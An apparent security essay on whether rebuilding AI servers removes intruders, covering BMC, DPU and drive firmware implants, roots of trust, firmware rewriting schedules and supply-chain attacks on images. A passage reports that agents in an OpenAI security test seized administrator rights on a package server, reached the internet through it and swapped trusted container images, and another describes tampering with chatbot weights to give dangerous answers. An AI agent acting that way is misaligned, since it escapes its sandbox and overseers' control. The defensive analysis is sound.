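In 2019 Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security products, tested whether a cloud customer could leave altered firmware on a server for the next customer. Its researchers rented a bare-metal server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the firmware of its baseboard management controller (BMC), added a BMC account and gave the server back. When they rented the same machine again, the account was gone but the changed firmware was still there. They named the weakness Cloudborne. IBM responded by rewriting the BMC's firmware before each new rental, even if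 the BMC already reported the latest version.

Eclypsium's Cloudborne demonstration showed that a provider could follow its own cleaning procedure in full and still hand over a machine with altered firmware. The researchers did not find another customer's implant. In a 2026 press release, Binarly warns that firmware implants could survive the preparation of AI servers for new customers in the same way. The press release advertises Binarly's products, but its warning is consistent with Eclypsium's findings.

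Moore reports that some bare-metal providers now switch off the channel between the server and the BMC. This makes it harder for a customer to get into the BMC from a rented server. A customer can't easily confirm that the provider did this before the previous rental.

### When the BMC accepts forged firmware

Manufacturers sign their firmware so that a BMC can reject anything else. Researchers bypassed this check several times in just over a year on Supermicro servers, which are common in AI data centres.

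*Broken Trust*, a Binarly report (Ivanov, 2025), describes how the BMC checks the signature on a new firmware image. The BMC first reads the manufacturer's public key from the firmware it is already running. It then reads a table in the new image that lists which regions the signature covers, and computes a single hash of those regions. Finally, it uses the key to test whether the signature matches the hash.

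The weakness was that the table came from the image being checked. An attacker could keep a genuine copy of the signed contents in an unused part of the image, point the table at that copy, and put his own code where the BMC would run it. The hash still matched because the BMC had checked the genuine copy instead of the code it would run, so the attacker didn't need to steal a signing key or break the signature algorithm.

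NVIDIA's security researchers found the original flaw, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. Binarly got around that fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro fixed both in September 2025, and Binarly got around those fixes the next month. Supermicro released a third round of fixes in January 2026. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, reviewed the new code and concluded that it resolves the problem, with two reservations. The first is that Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys. The second is that on one of the two motherboards he examined, the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the protected environment that held the old one. An intruder with full control of the BMC might therefore be able to skip it.

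Ivanov's 2025 tests also showed that one board's root of trust checked only the first program in the BMC's startup, not the kernel it loaded, so Binarly's altered kernel ran.

An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC before he can use any of these flaws, but he could then use them to turn brief access into a foothold that lasts for years. Binarly compared the flaws disclosed in September 2025 with its own firmware collection and identified hundreds of affected Supermicro products, according to PurePC's *Hakerzy mogą zainfekować płyty główne serwerów Supermicro nieusuwalnymi wirusami*. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the flaws in an attack. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none" for one of the two flaws Supermicro fixed in 2026. CISA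 made that assessment in January 2026, soon after the fix came out.

### How many BMCs an intruder could reach

CISA says attackers have exploited CVE-2024-54085, a separate flaw in AMI's BMC software that lets them bypass the login over the network. According to Cyber Security News, Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025, and CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited flaws on 25 June, reportedly as the first BMC flaw on the list. Many manufacturers use AMI's software in their servers. TechSpot names Dell, HPE, Lenovo and NVIDIA among them, though not all of their products use it. The listing is evidence of break-ins, but it doesn't establish that the attackers left implants.

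Many BMCs are easier to reach than they should be. Administrators are supposed to keep them on a separate network, but Kerner explains in *Network World* that on some servers the BMC and the operating system share a network port. After a fault or a reset, the BMC can pick up an address on whatever network that port connects to, including the public internet.

The security company Lava counted 36,872 BMCs on the public internet in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login*. About two-thirds of them, 24,650, would give anyone who asked a value computed from an account's password. An attacker can then test guesses against that value on his own computer, where the BMC can't count failed attempts or lock the account. The flaw is part of IPMI, an older standard for managing BMCs, and has been public since 2013.

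Lava judged that attackers could work out about a third of the passwords from public word lists or predictable factory formats. It also recovered the factory passwords of two servers at a US company that rents out GPU machines. The company closed the exposure after Lava reported it. BTW Media cautions against using these two servers to judge how common the problem is among Supermicro's customers. Lava's researchers didn't log in, so they couldn't have found an implant on either server.

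Moore's own scans, presented in August 2026, found about 82,000 BMCs on the internet. The two totals are hard to compare because Moore searched for many kinds of login page as well as IPMI. It is also unclear whether exposure has fallen over time. Rapid7 (2013) counted over 35,000 exposed BMCs from Supermicro alone, and Moore cites a survey from the same year that found 100,000 of all makes.

Moore also announced 123 confirmed flaws in BMCs and similar devices. Most require a valid login, but four chains of flaws in three suppliers' software give an attacker administrator access without one.

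| Devices an attacker could take over without a password | Before the new flaws | With the new flaws |
|---|---|---|
| On the public internet | 2.0% | 22.9% |
| Inside companies' networks | 8.3% | 29.2% |

The internet figures are probably too low. About a fifth of the devices that answered Moore's scan were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers. He included them in the total but did not test them. Removing them would raise 22.9% to nearly 30%, about the same as inside companies. The internal figures come from a sample of networks that runZero's customers scan, which may not be typical. The DEF CON edition of Moore's *Lights Out* also counts weak and default passwords, and gives 21% on the internet and 30% inside companies.

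The internal figure matters more for rebuilding. An AI developer is unlikely to connect its BMCs to the internet on purpose, but an intruder who has reached one server may be able to reach the BMCs of many others. If 30% of them accept him without a password, he would have about 600 BMCs in which to hide from a rebuild in a fleet of 2,048 servers.

Several of the new flaws are in OpenBMC, a free BMC system that many companies build on. Kerner says it runs on Supermicro's newest servers, NVIDIA's BlueField cards and the machines of Google and other very large operators. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) reports that runZero published the OpenBMC flaws on 15 September 2026.

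### Network cards and data processing units

A network card has a processor that handles data as it arrives, and the card can usually write directly to the server's memory to save the main processor work. In 2010, researchers at the French government's cybersecurity agency took over one card's processor by sending it specially made network traffic. The same year, Guillaume Delugré ran his own code in the firmware of a common Broadcom card. Both were laboratory demonstrations, and no network-card implant from a real attack appears to be public.

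AI data centres increasingly use a more powerful kind of network card, the data processing unit (DPU). A DPU runs its own operating system and takes over networking, encryption and some security checks from the server. One widely used example is NVIDIA's BlueField. The company's *BlueField Troubleshooting Guide* describes a system image for the card and a separate BMC to manage it. A server with one BlueField card therefore has at least three systems to rebuild besides its main one: the server's BMC, the DPU and the DPU's BMC.

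In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael describe what they call the first known DPU bootkit. They got past Secure Boot on a BlueField-3 card, took control of its startup, and then attacked the server's memory from the card. Reimaging the server's disks would not remove such a bootkit, because it starts on the DPU. Reinstalling the DPU's own system might remove it, depending on where the bootkit keeps its code.

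Operators also rely on DPUs to keep customers apart, so a flaw in a DPU is more serious. In July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed a BlueField-3 flaw with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Cyber Security News describes an attack that exploits the flaw from a virtual machine. As with Januscape, deleting the virtual machine afterwards would not remove an intruder who had already escaped from it.

### The attack on chatbot answers

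On 29 October 2026 CNN reported that researchers at Eclypsium had changed a chatbot's answers by tampering with the hardware it ran on. They altered the model's weights while it was running on NVIDIA equipment. One altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. Scripps News carries CNN's account in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

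The attack generally requires network access to a DPU or BMC, and the operator must have switched off certain protections. The attacker can then read and change the server's memory from the DPU. Eclypsium says the attack takes less than a minute. NVIDIA replied that the research contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protections can block the attack.

The change that CNN describes does not survive a rebuild, or even a restart, because it exists only in memory. When the server loads a clean copy of the weights, the model gives its normal answers again. But an attacker who keeps access to the DPU or BMC can make the same change in under a minute after every rebuild. Checking the signature on the weights would not reveal the change, for the same reason that dm-verity misses Copy Fail.

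CNN's account doesn't mention an implant in the DPU's firmware. Lyakhov and Michael's bootkit would be one way to keep such access. It comes from the same company and also attacks the server's memory from an NVIDIA DPU, so it may be part of the same research, but neither account confirms this.

### Drives and GPUs

A hard drive or solid-state drive has a controller that finds and returns the data the server requests. The controller's firmware is on a chip or in a reserved part of the disk that ordinary reads and writes can't reach. Erasing the whole drive therefore erases only the space the controller makes available to the server. A drive with altered firmware could accept a known-good image and later return a changed version of one file.

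In 2015 Kaspersky reported that a group it called the Equation Group had tools that could rewrite the firmware of drives from more than a dozen brands. Kaspersky had found very few victims of these tools and concluded that the group saved the tools for its most valuable targets. A check such as dm-verity would catch a changed file on a read-only system. It wouldn't help if the drive also supplied the checking program, unless the boot firmware checked that program first.

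GPUs boot from firmware on their own cards and hold the weights that a thief wants. An implant there would be valuable, but none from a real attack appears to be public. The best-known recent attack on GPUs targets their memory instead of their firmware. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes two research teams that flipped individual bits in the memory of NVIDIA cards and used the errors to take control of the whole server. The flipped bits disappear when the memory loses power, but the attack still threatens a rebuild indirectly, because an intruder who has full control of a server for a few minutes may be able to write an implant into its BMC.

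### How common are these implants?

Public reports describe only a handful of implants of this kind, several of them found on very few machines, perhaps because most intruders don't need them. A stolen password or an unmonitored firewall gives lasting access with much less effort, and works on any make of server. Firmware code usually has to match a particular model, and a mistake can stop the machine from starting, which draws attention.

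The other explanation is that few people look for these implants. Security software runs on the operating system and doesn't examine the BMC or the drive's controller. After a break-in, a company often reimages a server and returns it to service without reading its flash chips. If an implant then let the intruder back in, the company would blame a new attack. iLOBleed had been on servers for about a year before anyone described it.

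Both explanations are probably partly right. If implants were common in ordinary crime, investigators would have come across more of them, because criminals attack many victims and make mistakes. That argument is much weaker for intelligence services, which choose a few targets and can afford to build an implant for one model of server. Researchers linked most of the known cases to states or to groups with similar resources, which fits this pattern.

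The risk is therefore probably low for an average business and much higher for a company with valuable model weights. AI developers also buy thousands of identical servers, so an implant that works on one will probably work on all of them.

Exposure scans count the BMCs that an intruder could enter, not those an intruder has entered, so they can't show how common implants are. An operator could learn more by picking servers at random and comparing the contents of their flash chips with the manufacturer's originals. If he examined 300 and found no implant, he could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of his servers had one. He would have to read the chips directly, because a BMC with an implant like iLOBleed could report that its firmware was clean.

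## How can firmware be returned to a known-good state?

An administrator usually updates firmware by sending a new version to the component, where the firmware already running installs it. An implant in that firmware can discard the new version and report success, as iLOBleed did.

The operator can restore the firmware by rewriting the chip from outside, without running any of the firmware on it. The operator can also have a separate chip check the firmware before it runs, or replace the hardware.

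In *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, the public draft of NIST SP 800-193, Regenscheid (2017) asks manufacturers to build three functions into a machine's components. Protection keeps unauthorised code out, mainly by accepting only signed updates. Detection finds changes to firmware or its important settings, and recovery restores the affected firmware or settings. The final 2018 edition keeps all three functions.

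The draft calls a machine "protected" if its critical components have the first function, "recoverable" if they have the other two, and "resilient" if they have all three. A machine that is only protected may keep an intruder out but can't necessarily remove one who is already there. NIST's newer requirement on boot firmware, 03.14.10E, has the same limit. A buyer who wants a way to remove firmware implants should therefore look for machines that are at least recoverable.

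### Rewriting a chip from outside

Oracle's cloud business rewrites the firmware of its servers between customers, which addresses the weakness behind Cloudborne. According to Oracle's *Secure Compute*, it does this for every type of server it rents out.

Carne, who co-wrote Oracle's account of the process, describes a custom root of trust in each server. It starts before almost everything else, and customers' programs can't reach it. The rewriting then goes in this order:

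1. The root of trust gets a known-good image of the BMC's firmware from Oracle's control plane and verifies it. It sends electrical signals to the BMC's pins to erase the BMC's storage, then writes the new image. The old firmware plays no part in this, so an implant can't fake the result.
2. The BMC starts from the clean firmware. It has a direct connection to the flash chip that holds the server's boot firmware, so it can erase and rewrite that chip without running the old code.
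3. The main processor starts from the clean boot firmware. Oracle then rewrites the firmware of the network cards, drives and GPUs.

Oracle's engineers recorded the electrical signals to confirm that the root of trust sent commands such as "chip erase". If any part of the process fails, the security team investigates, and no customer gets the server until they finish.

In the last step, Oracle forces some components into a startup mode in which they run only code from read-only memory, and that code installs the new firmware. For others it uses the supplier's tools, which may depend on the firmware they are replacing. Carne doesn't specify which components need which method, so it's unclear whether an implant in a drive or a GPU could still fake its own removal.

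Oracle considered checking firmware at startup instead, but the usual methods depend on complicated UEFI code with a history of flaws. It also considered blocking customers from changing firmware, but decided against this because some want particular versions or settings.

An operator without such custom hardware can have a technician connect a programming device to a flash chip and rewrite it directly. This is practical for a few suspect servers but not for thousands. Some components have their own recovery method. NVIDIA's *Bare-metal Reprovisioning* explains how to store known-good images for a BlueField card in the card's BMC. This makes recovery quick, but an intruder with full control of that BMC might be able to replace the images. The operator would then rely on the card to reject any image without a valid signature.

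### One boot from power-on to the release of keys

Rewriting firmware takes a server out of service, so operators also need a quicker way to check whether the firmware has changed. Google's documents describe how its servers check their firmware for changes each time they start.

Google places its own root of trust, a chip called Titan, between a processor and the flash chip that holds its boot firmware. Google's *Titan hardware chip* describes how, at power-on, Titan holds the main processor in reset, so that it runs nothing, while Titan tests its own memory and checks the signature on its own firmware. Titan then reads the boot firmware and checks its signature before letting the processor start. An implant in the boot firmware can't interfere with these checks, because the processor hasn't yet run any of it.

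Titan also measures the boot firmware, which means computing a hash of it. The boot firmware measures the next stage before starting it, and each later stage does the same. Many servers record these measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip. Software can't simply write a value into the TPM's registers. It can only submit a measurement, which the TPM combines with what is already there:

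New value = hash(old value, new measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and their order. A malicious kernel can add measurements after it starts, but it can't remove the measurement that the previous stage took of it. The machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* explains that software can replay this log to recompute the register's value, which helps an investigator find the stage that changed.

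The server then has to prove its measurements to another machine, the verifier, by sending an attestation, which is a report that the root of trust signs with a key unique to that chip. The verifier first sends a random number, which the chip includes in the signed report. Without that number, an intruder could save a good report, alter the firmware, and send the old report whenever the verifier asked for a new one.

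In Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*, the program that assigns jobs does this check before it gives a server any work. It requests a report from each root of trust in the server, often through the BMC. A compromised BMC could block a report but couldn't change one without invalidating its signature. The program compares the reports with a signed policy for that server, which lists each root of trust, its firmware version and the measurements it should report. If everything matches, the server receives user data and short-lived credentials.

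An AI developer could protect encrypted weights the same way, with a key server that releases the decryption key only to servers that pass the check. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the user's device does the equivalent check before it sends a request.

Google also encrypts each server's long-term credential so that Titan can decrypt it only if the server's measurements show that it has started the expected software. An altered server then can't prove its identity to the others or join its cluster.

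### Blocking code and recording it

The signature check in this sequence is an example of secure boot, and the chain of hashes is called measured boot. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, defines secure boot as checking all code before it runs, for example by confirming that it has an approved signature. Measured boot records what ran and leaves the verifier to decide whether to trust the machine.

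If an intruder replaces a server's boot program with an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw, secure boot lets it run unless somebody has banned that version. Measured boot also lets it run, but the verifier withholds the keys because the program's hash differs from the expected one.

Measured boot alone doesn't stop malicious code from running. A server that fails the check has no key to the weights, but an implant on it could still attack other servers over the network. Operators therefore also need secure boot, and should isolate any server that fails the check.

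Google finds that bugs in software updates cause most failed checks, so it automatically stops an update when failures rise. It also tries to reimage each server that failed. If a firmware implant caused the failure, the server will keep failing and will get no customer jobs.

If a server still fails after reimaging while others with the same software pass, the operator should copy the contents of its flash chips and then rewrite its firmware. Regenscheid warns that recovery can destroy evidence of an attack and recommends keeping the altered firmware where practical.

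### What the makers' designs cover

Titan covers the processor that Google pairs it with, which may be a main processor, a BMC or an AI accelerator. An early Google paper, *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement*, describes trying it with the controller on a network card. Google's newer machines often contain several roots of trust, such as one for the main processor and another for the network card. The published documents don't list which parts of Google's AI servers have a root of trust.

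OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust that Google and its partners started in 2019. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI, reports that Chromebooks now use OpenTitan and that Google planned to put it in its data centres later in 2026.

AWS uses the Nitro Controller, a separate computer on a card, together with the Nitro Security Chip on the motherboard. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the security chip holds the main processors and the BMC in reset while the controller checks the boot firmware, the BMC's firmware and "all other system firmware". When a customer rents a whole physical server, the chip also prevents the main processors from updating firmware. AWS thus blocks the changes that Oracle allows and later erases. AWS mentions GPUs but doesn't say whether the controller checks their firmware.

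Caliptra puts the root of trust inside each chip. Microsoft founded it with AMD, Google and NVIDIA in 2022 as an open design that any chip maker can use. The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, covers processors, GPUs, network cards and solid-state drives, and version 2.0 adds hard drives, BMCs and power supplies. The core of Caliptra proves a chip's identity and measures its firmware, which could reveal an implant. It doesn't install updates or repair damage, so removing the implant requires either Caliptra's larger subsystem, which the chip maker has to add, or another root of trust in the server.

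Components also need a common way to report their measurements. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard that lets a verifier get signed measurements from parts made by different companies. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists measurements for its network devices, including the firmware version, a hash of one part of the firmware and hashes of several groups of settings.

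Google's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a check of the GPU and its driver. The security company CENSUS tested such checks on a Google server with NVIDIA H100 GPUs, using services from Intel and NVIDIA. A customer who uses these services has to accept Intel's and NVIDIA's judgement of their own hardware.

| Design | Firmware it covers | What it leaves out or doesn't specify |
|---|---|---|
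| Google's Titan | The boot firmware of the processor it is paired with | Parts that have no root of trust |
| AWS Nitro | Boot firmware, BMC and other system firmware | Whether this includes GPU firmware |
| Oracle's rewriting | BMC, boot firmware, network cards, drives and GPUs | Which parts depend on suppliers' tools |
| Caliptra core | The chip that contains it | Updates and recovery |

These descriptions come from the makers. A design meant to cover a component can still have a faulty check, as the Supermicro bypasses showed.

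### How the checks can fail

An intruder who can install old signed firmware can bring back a flaw the manufacturer has since fixed. Regenscheid's draft therefore requires the update process to be able to block unauthorised returns to versions with known weaknesses. Operators sometimes need an older version because the new one is faulty, so the draft allows a separate process for this, which might require someone to be physically present.

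Titan, Google's security chip, uses keys that depend on its firmware version. Version 8 can obtain the keys for versions up to 8 but not the key for version 9. If version 8 has a serious flaw, Google releases version 9 and encrypts each server's new credential with the version 9 key. An intruder who puts version 8 back on the chip can't decrypt the new credential.

Rewriting from outside needs the same care because, as with reimaging, an image older than the fix restores the flaw.

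A verifier can judge a measurement only if it knows the expected value. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* provides reference values for each release, but only for measurements that are the same on every machine. For the processor in one of its network switches, NVIDIA says attestation currently covers the core boot firmware, its drivers and security settings. These measurements occupy two of the TPM's registers, and a standard TPM has at least 24. NVIDIA's published reference files also omit some of the measurements that its network devices report.

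An operator that lacks some reference values can record each server's measurements on delivery and check for changes later. This would reveal an implant added after delivery but not one already present, which would be recorded as part of the server's normal state. Google has an easier task because it keeps its own record of the hardware and software that should be in each machine. Most AI developers buy servers with parts from many suppliers and need reference values from all of them.

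Regenscheid defines a root of trust as something whose misbehaviour nobody can detect. An intruder who controls it can make it sign any measurements. Google can recover from flaws in the updatable firmware of its Titan chip. A chip's read-only code can't be changed, which protects it from tampering but means that a flaw in it usually requires replacing the chip.

A stolen signing key has a similar effect. deeglaze points out in *Move fast, make shit* that extracting the secrets from one machine can be enough to defeat a system for protecting customers' data from a cloud company, because the company can send a chosen customer's job to that machine, where forged reports will pass every check. Google's policy for its own servers limits the damage by naming the exact chip each server should contain, so a forged report would pass only for the machine whose key was stolen.

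Someone with physical access can also attach a device to the wires between a processor and a separate root of trust. Google plans for this attack and is supporting Caliptra partly because it puts the root of trust inside the processor, where there are no such wires. Caliptra's specification does not cover attackers who open the chip's package.

Measured boot records what a machine loads at startup, so it does not detect an intruder who enters later and works only in memory. dm-verity's check of the disk has the same limitation.

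### When the maker recommends replacement

In May 2023 the security company Barracuda patched a flaw in its email gateways, appliances that scan companies' email for malicious attachments. Attackers had been using the flaw since October 2022. On 6 June, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2023), Barracuda told customers to replace every affected appliance, regardless of which patches they had installed. It offered the replacements free.

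Barracuda said it gave this advice because it couldn't guarantee that it had removed the malware, according to ITPro's *FBI alerts Barracuda customers after ineffective patch*. Some readers went further and inferred an implant deep in the hardware. Rapid7 (2023) wrote that the advice implied malware that could survive wiping the device. In August the FBI called the patches ineffective and said it considered all affected appliances compromised, according to Tenable's *CVE-2023-2868*. It also advised customers to isolate and replace them.

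The case is still useful because a maker that fully understood its own product decided that replacement was more reliable than cleaning. Replacing an email gateway is an easy choice, but a server with eight high-end GPUs can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It would be more sensible for the server's operator to replace only the suspect part, such as the motherboard with its BMC, and rewrite the firmware on the rest. The operator should also check the new part, which may arrive with old firmware.

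### How often to rewrite firmware

Rewriting all firmware at every refresh would be the simplest rule, but it has drawbacks. There is little public data on them, so these estimates are rough.

Rewriting firmware wears out flash chips, though probably too slowly to matter. Makers commonly rate the chips that hold boot firmware for about 100,000 erasures, and daily rewriting would use fewer than 2,000 in five years.

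Downtime is a bigger drawback. If rewriting all the firmware takes a server out of service for an extra hour, doing it daily uses about 4% of the fleet's capacity, while doing it every 90 days uses about 0.05%.

Failed rewrites may be the main obstacle. A power cut during a rewrite can leave a component unable to start, and a technician may then have to repair or replace it. If one rewrite in 10,000 fails this way, each full round of rewriting would disable about three parts in a fleet of 2,048 servers with 15 rewritable parts each. That is about 1,100 parts a year with daily rewriting, compared with about 12 with rewriting every 90 days. Regenscheid's draft reduces this risk by requiring the part that checks updates to survive a power cut during its own update.

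A sensible compromise is to refresh software often, check firmware at every start, and rewrite firmware rarely or on suspicion.

| Layer | Routine | Additional occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and programs | Reimage daily or weekly | After any break-in |
| Firmware that a root of trust checks | Check at every start, before releasing keys | Rewrite if the check fails or an intruder had full control of the server |
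| Firmware that nothing checks | Rewrite every few months | On delivery, after repair, between customers and after any break-in |
| Hardware | None | Replace if rewriting fails or the operator can't reach the chip without running its old firmware |

The operator should use most of the rewrites on components that nothing checks, because an implant there can stay until the next rewrite. If the operator rewrites a component every 90 days, an implant installed at a random time would stay for 45 days on average. Listing which components each check covers is therefore as important as choosing the interval.

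Checking firmware at every start also depends on restarting the servers. A server that runs through a 54-day training run without restarting isn't checked during that time, so the operator should restart every server during planned stops. On many servers, the BMC keeps running when the main processor restarts. Unless the design resets both, as AWS's does, the operator has to restart the BMC separately, or its firmware may go months without a startup check.

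## What if the known-good image is itself compromised?

If an intruder alters the image, each rebuild replaces a clean system with a compromised one, so he no longer has to break into hosts one at a time. He has a foothold on every host in the fleet within one refresh interval, and rebuilding more often shortens that time.

An intruder can compromise an image without reaching the stored copy. Images come from a build pipeline made up of source code, packages, compilers and servers, and a change to any of these can end up in the image.

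### How fast a bad image spreads

Suppose an operator rebuilds each of 2,000 hosts once a week and spreads the work evenly over the seven days. About 286 hosts a day, or 12 an hour, receive the newest image. If that image contains a foothold and nobody notices, the intruder has access to about 571 hosts after two days and all 2,000 after a week.

A trial release slows this down. The operator installs the new image on a few hosts, watches them, and continues only if nothing looks wrong. Meanwhile, the operator keeps rebuilding the other hosts from the previous image, so they don't miss a refresh but get the new patches later. The table compares the weekly schedule with one that starts with a week's trial on 20 hosts.

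| Time until somebody notices | Hosts with the bad image, no trial | Hosts with the bad image, after a trial on 20 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 30 | 20 |
| 2 days | 571 | 20 |
| 7 days | 2,000 | 20 |
| 10 days | 2,000 | 869 |
| 14 days | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The trial is useful only if the foothold does something visible before the trial ends. The backdoor in the SolarWinds attack, described below, stayed idle for up to two weeks after installation. Other malicious code runs only in a real working environment. Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* describes Python packages with encrypted harmful code. The decryption key was the name of a module that the victim's program had already loaded, so a test that loaded only the package found nothing. Trial hosts should therefore do real work, though an operator could have them run a less valuable model.

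When the operator discovers a bad image, switching back to the old one on the normal weekly schedule is too slow. A host that received the bad image yesterday isn't due for another rebuild for six days. The operator should rebuild the affected hosts immediately and replace every credential they held.

### From source code to build server

**Source code.** XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Over about two years, someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work for the project and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on some servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating why logins on a test machine took half a second longer than usual, and disclosed it on 29 March. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux, because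 stable versions adopt new releases slowly. Part of the code that activated the backdoor was in the release archive but not in the public source repository, so a review of the repository alone would have missed it.

**Packages.** AI software depends on packages that other people write and publish in registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. LiteLLM, for example, is a Python package that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* describes how attackers compromised it in March 2026. LiteLLM's build pipeline automatically downloaded the newest version of Trivy, a security scanner, and attackers had hidden malware in that version. The malware stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which the attackers used to publish two versions of their own. LiteLLM says these were available for about 40 minutes,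 but Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says about three hours.

The March attack on LiteLLM did not affect its official container image. A university notice, METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, attributes this to the image's build, which installs exact package versions from a list instead of the newest ones. Another attack, on 21 October, did compromise the image. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the bad image was available for just over two and a half hours, under names that included "latest" and "main-stable".

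An operator who built one image a day at a random time, starting from LiteLLM's "latest" image, would have had about an 11% chance of picking up the malware. If that happened, the operator would have kept installing it on 286 hosts a day until somebody checked the image, because removing malware from a registry doesn't remove it from images that already contain it. If each host had instead fetched LiteLLM during its own rebuild, about 30 hosts would have received the malware and the later ones would have been clean. A single stored image is still the better choice, because the operator can inspect it before any host uses it.

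In November an attacker published two malicious versions of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) explains that the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the toolkit. On a server whose image contained either version, almost any AI program written in Python would have run the code.

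A compiler turns source code into a program that a machine can run. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson showed how a compiler could add a backdoor that does not appear in any source code.

In Thompson's attack, the attacker first changes the compiler to add a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see this change, so the attacker makes a second one that causes the compiler to add both changes whenever it compiles itself. The attacker compiles this source once and then deletes both changes from it. From then on, the clean source still produces a compromised compiler, because the existing compiler puts both changes back.

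No public case seems to match this attack fully. In the closest well-known case, in 2015, developers downloaded altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, from unofficial sites and unknowingly released infected iPhone apps.

**Build server.** SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. According to Krebs on Security (2021), intruders entered SolarWinds' development environment on 4 September 2019 and soon began testing ways to insert code into Orion.

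CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the program the intruders eventually put on a build server. Sunspot checked every second whether the server was compiling Orion. When it was, Sunspot replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, waited for the compiler to finish, and put the original back. A developer who read the file before or after the build would have seen nothing unusual. Sunspot also compared hashes before the swap, probably because a mismatched file could have broken the build and led developers to investigate.

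SolarWinds delivered the altered updates to as many as 18,000 customers, according to Vumetric's *'Sunspot' Malware Used to Insert Backdoor Into SolarWinds Product* (2021). SecurityWeek reports that the intruders appear to have sent further malware to only a few hundred of them. The attack became public in December 2020, more than 15 months after the intruders entered.

### OpenAI's package server

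An image can also change after the build, on the server that stores it. This happened in July 2026 on the package server that OpenAI's agents used during the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI used the server, which ran JFrog's Artifactory, to supply software to containers in its research environment without connecting them directly to the internet. OpenAI doesn't say that the server supplied builds of its public products, and it reports no effect on how those products worked.

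On 26 June agents in a security test used a flaw in the server to become administrators. They created administrator accounts and installed plugins that let them run commands. An alert the next day led OpenAI's staff to the test, but they decided not to stop it. The staff found the break-in on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made the server fail. They took the server offline and had a rebuilt one running early the next morning. They also removed a credential that many containers had shared, and blocked the flawed function.

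Less than two days later, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server. Removing the accounts and plugins had not fixed flaws in the server that OpenAI and JFrog didn't yet know about, and the agents could still connect to it.

Beginning on 9 July, agents altered the server's collection of container images. They got the server to fetch an image from an outside account they controlled and save it under the name of a trusted image. Any machine that then requested the trusted image could have received and run the agents' version. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. It later removed Artifactory from this research environment.

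A host can avoid using a swapped image by requesting the image by its hash instead of its name. If the image that arrives has a different hash, the host rejects it. The operator has to keep the list of approved hashes outside the image store, or an intruder there could change both.

An intruder can also leave the images alone and take over the system that installs them. In July 2021, criminals sent ransomware to as many as 1,500 businesses through Kaseya VSA, a tool IT contractors use to manage their clients' computers. Even if hosts accept only signed images, the intruder could order them all to install an old signed image with a known flaw. The deployment system should therefore refuse any image older than a set date unless a second person approves it.

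### Why signing would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack

A signature shows only who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. SolarWinds' developers worked on clean source code, but when the build server began to compile it, the intruders' malware, Sunspot, replaced one source file. The compiler produced a program with a backdoor, which SolarWinds signed as it did every release. Customers who checked the signature found it genuine because the intruders had made their change before the signing.

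The Hacker News (2021) mentions preliminary evidence that the intruders had also compromised SolarWinds' signing system. They didn't need to, because the company's normal process signed the backdoor for them. Keeping the signing key in dedicated hardware would have made it harder to steal, but SolarWinds would still have used it to sign the altered program.

Signatures protect an image between signing and installation. If OpenAI's test machines had accepted only images with the right publisher's signature, they would have rejected the swapped image.

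### Checking a program against its source

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework that Google proposed in 2021, requires a record of how each program was built. This record, called provenance, lists the source code, the build system and the build instructions. At Build Level 1, the record only has to exist. At Level 2, a hosted build service must sign it. At Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key inaccessible to the build steps.

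Provenance is useful only if someone checks it against the expected source. In LiteLLM's October attack, the build record for the container image listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the genuine repository is "BerriAI/litellm". An automatic comparison would have caught the extra hyphen, which a person could easily miss.

In May 2026, though, attackers got into the release pipeline of TanStack, which makes JavaScript tools for websites, and published malicious packages with valid provenance. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, counts 84 malicious files across 42 packages within six minutes, and describes them as the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Hundreds of npm and PyPI packages compromised in new Shai-Hulud attack*, the provenance met Build Level 3, and the same campaign reached packages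 from the AI developer Mistral. The provenance correctly showed that the packages came from the official pipeline, which the attackers were using.

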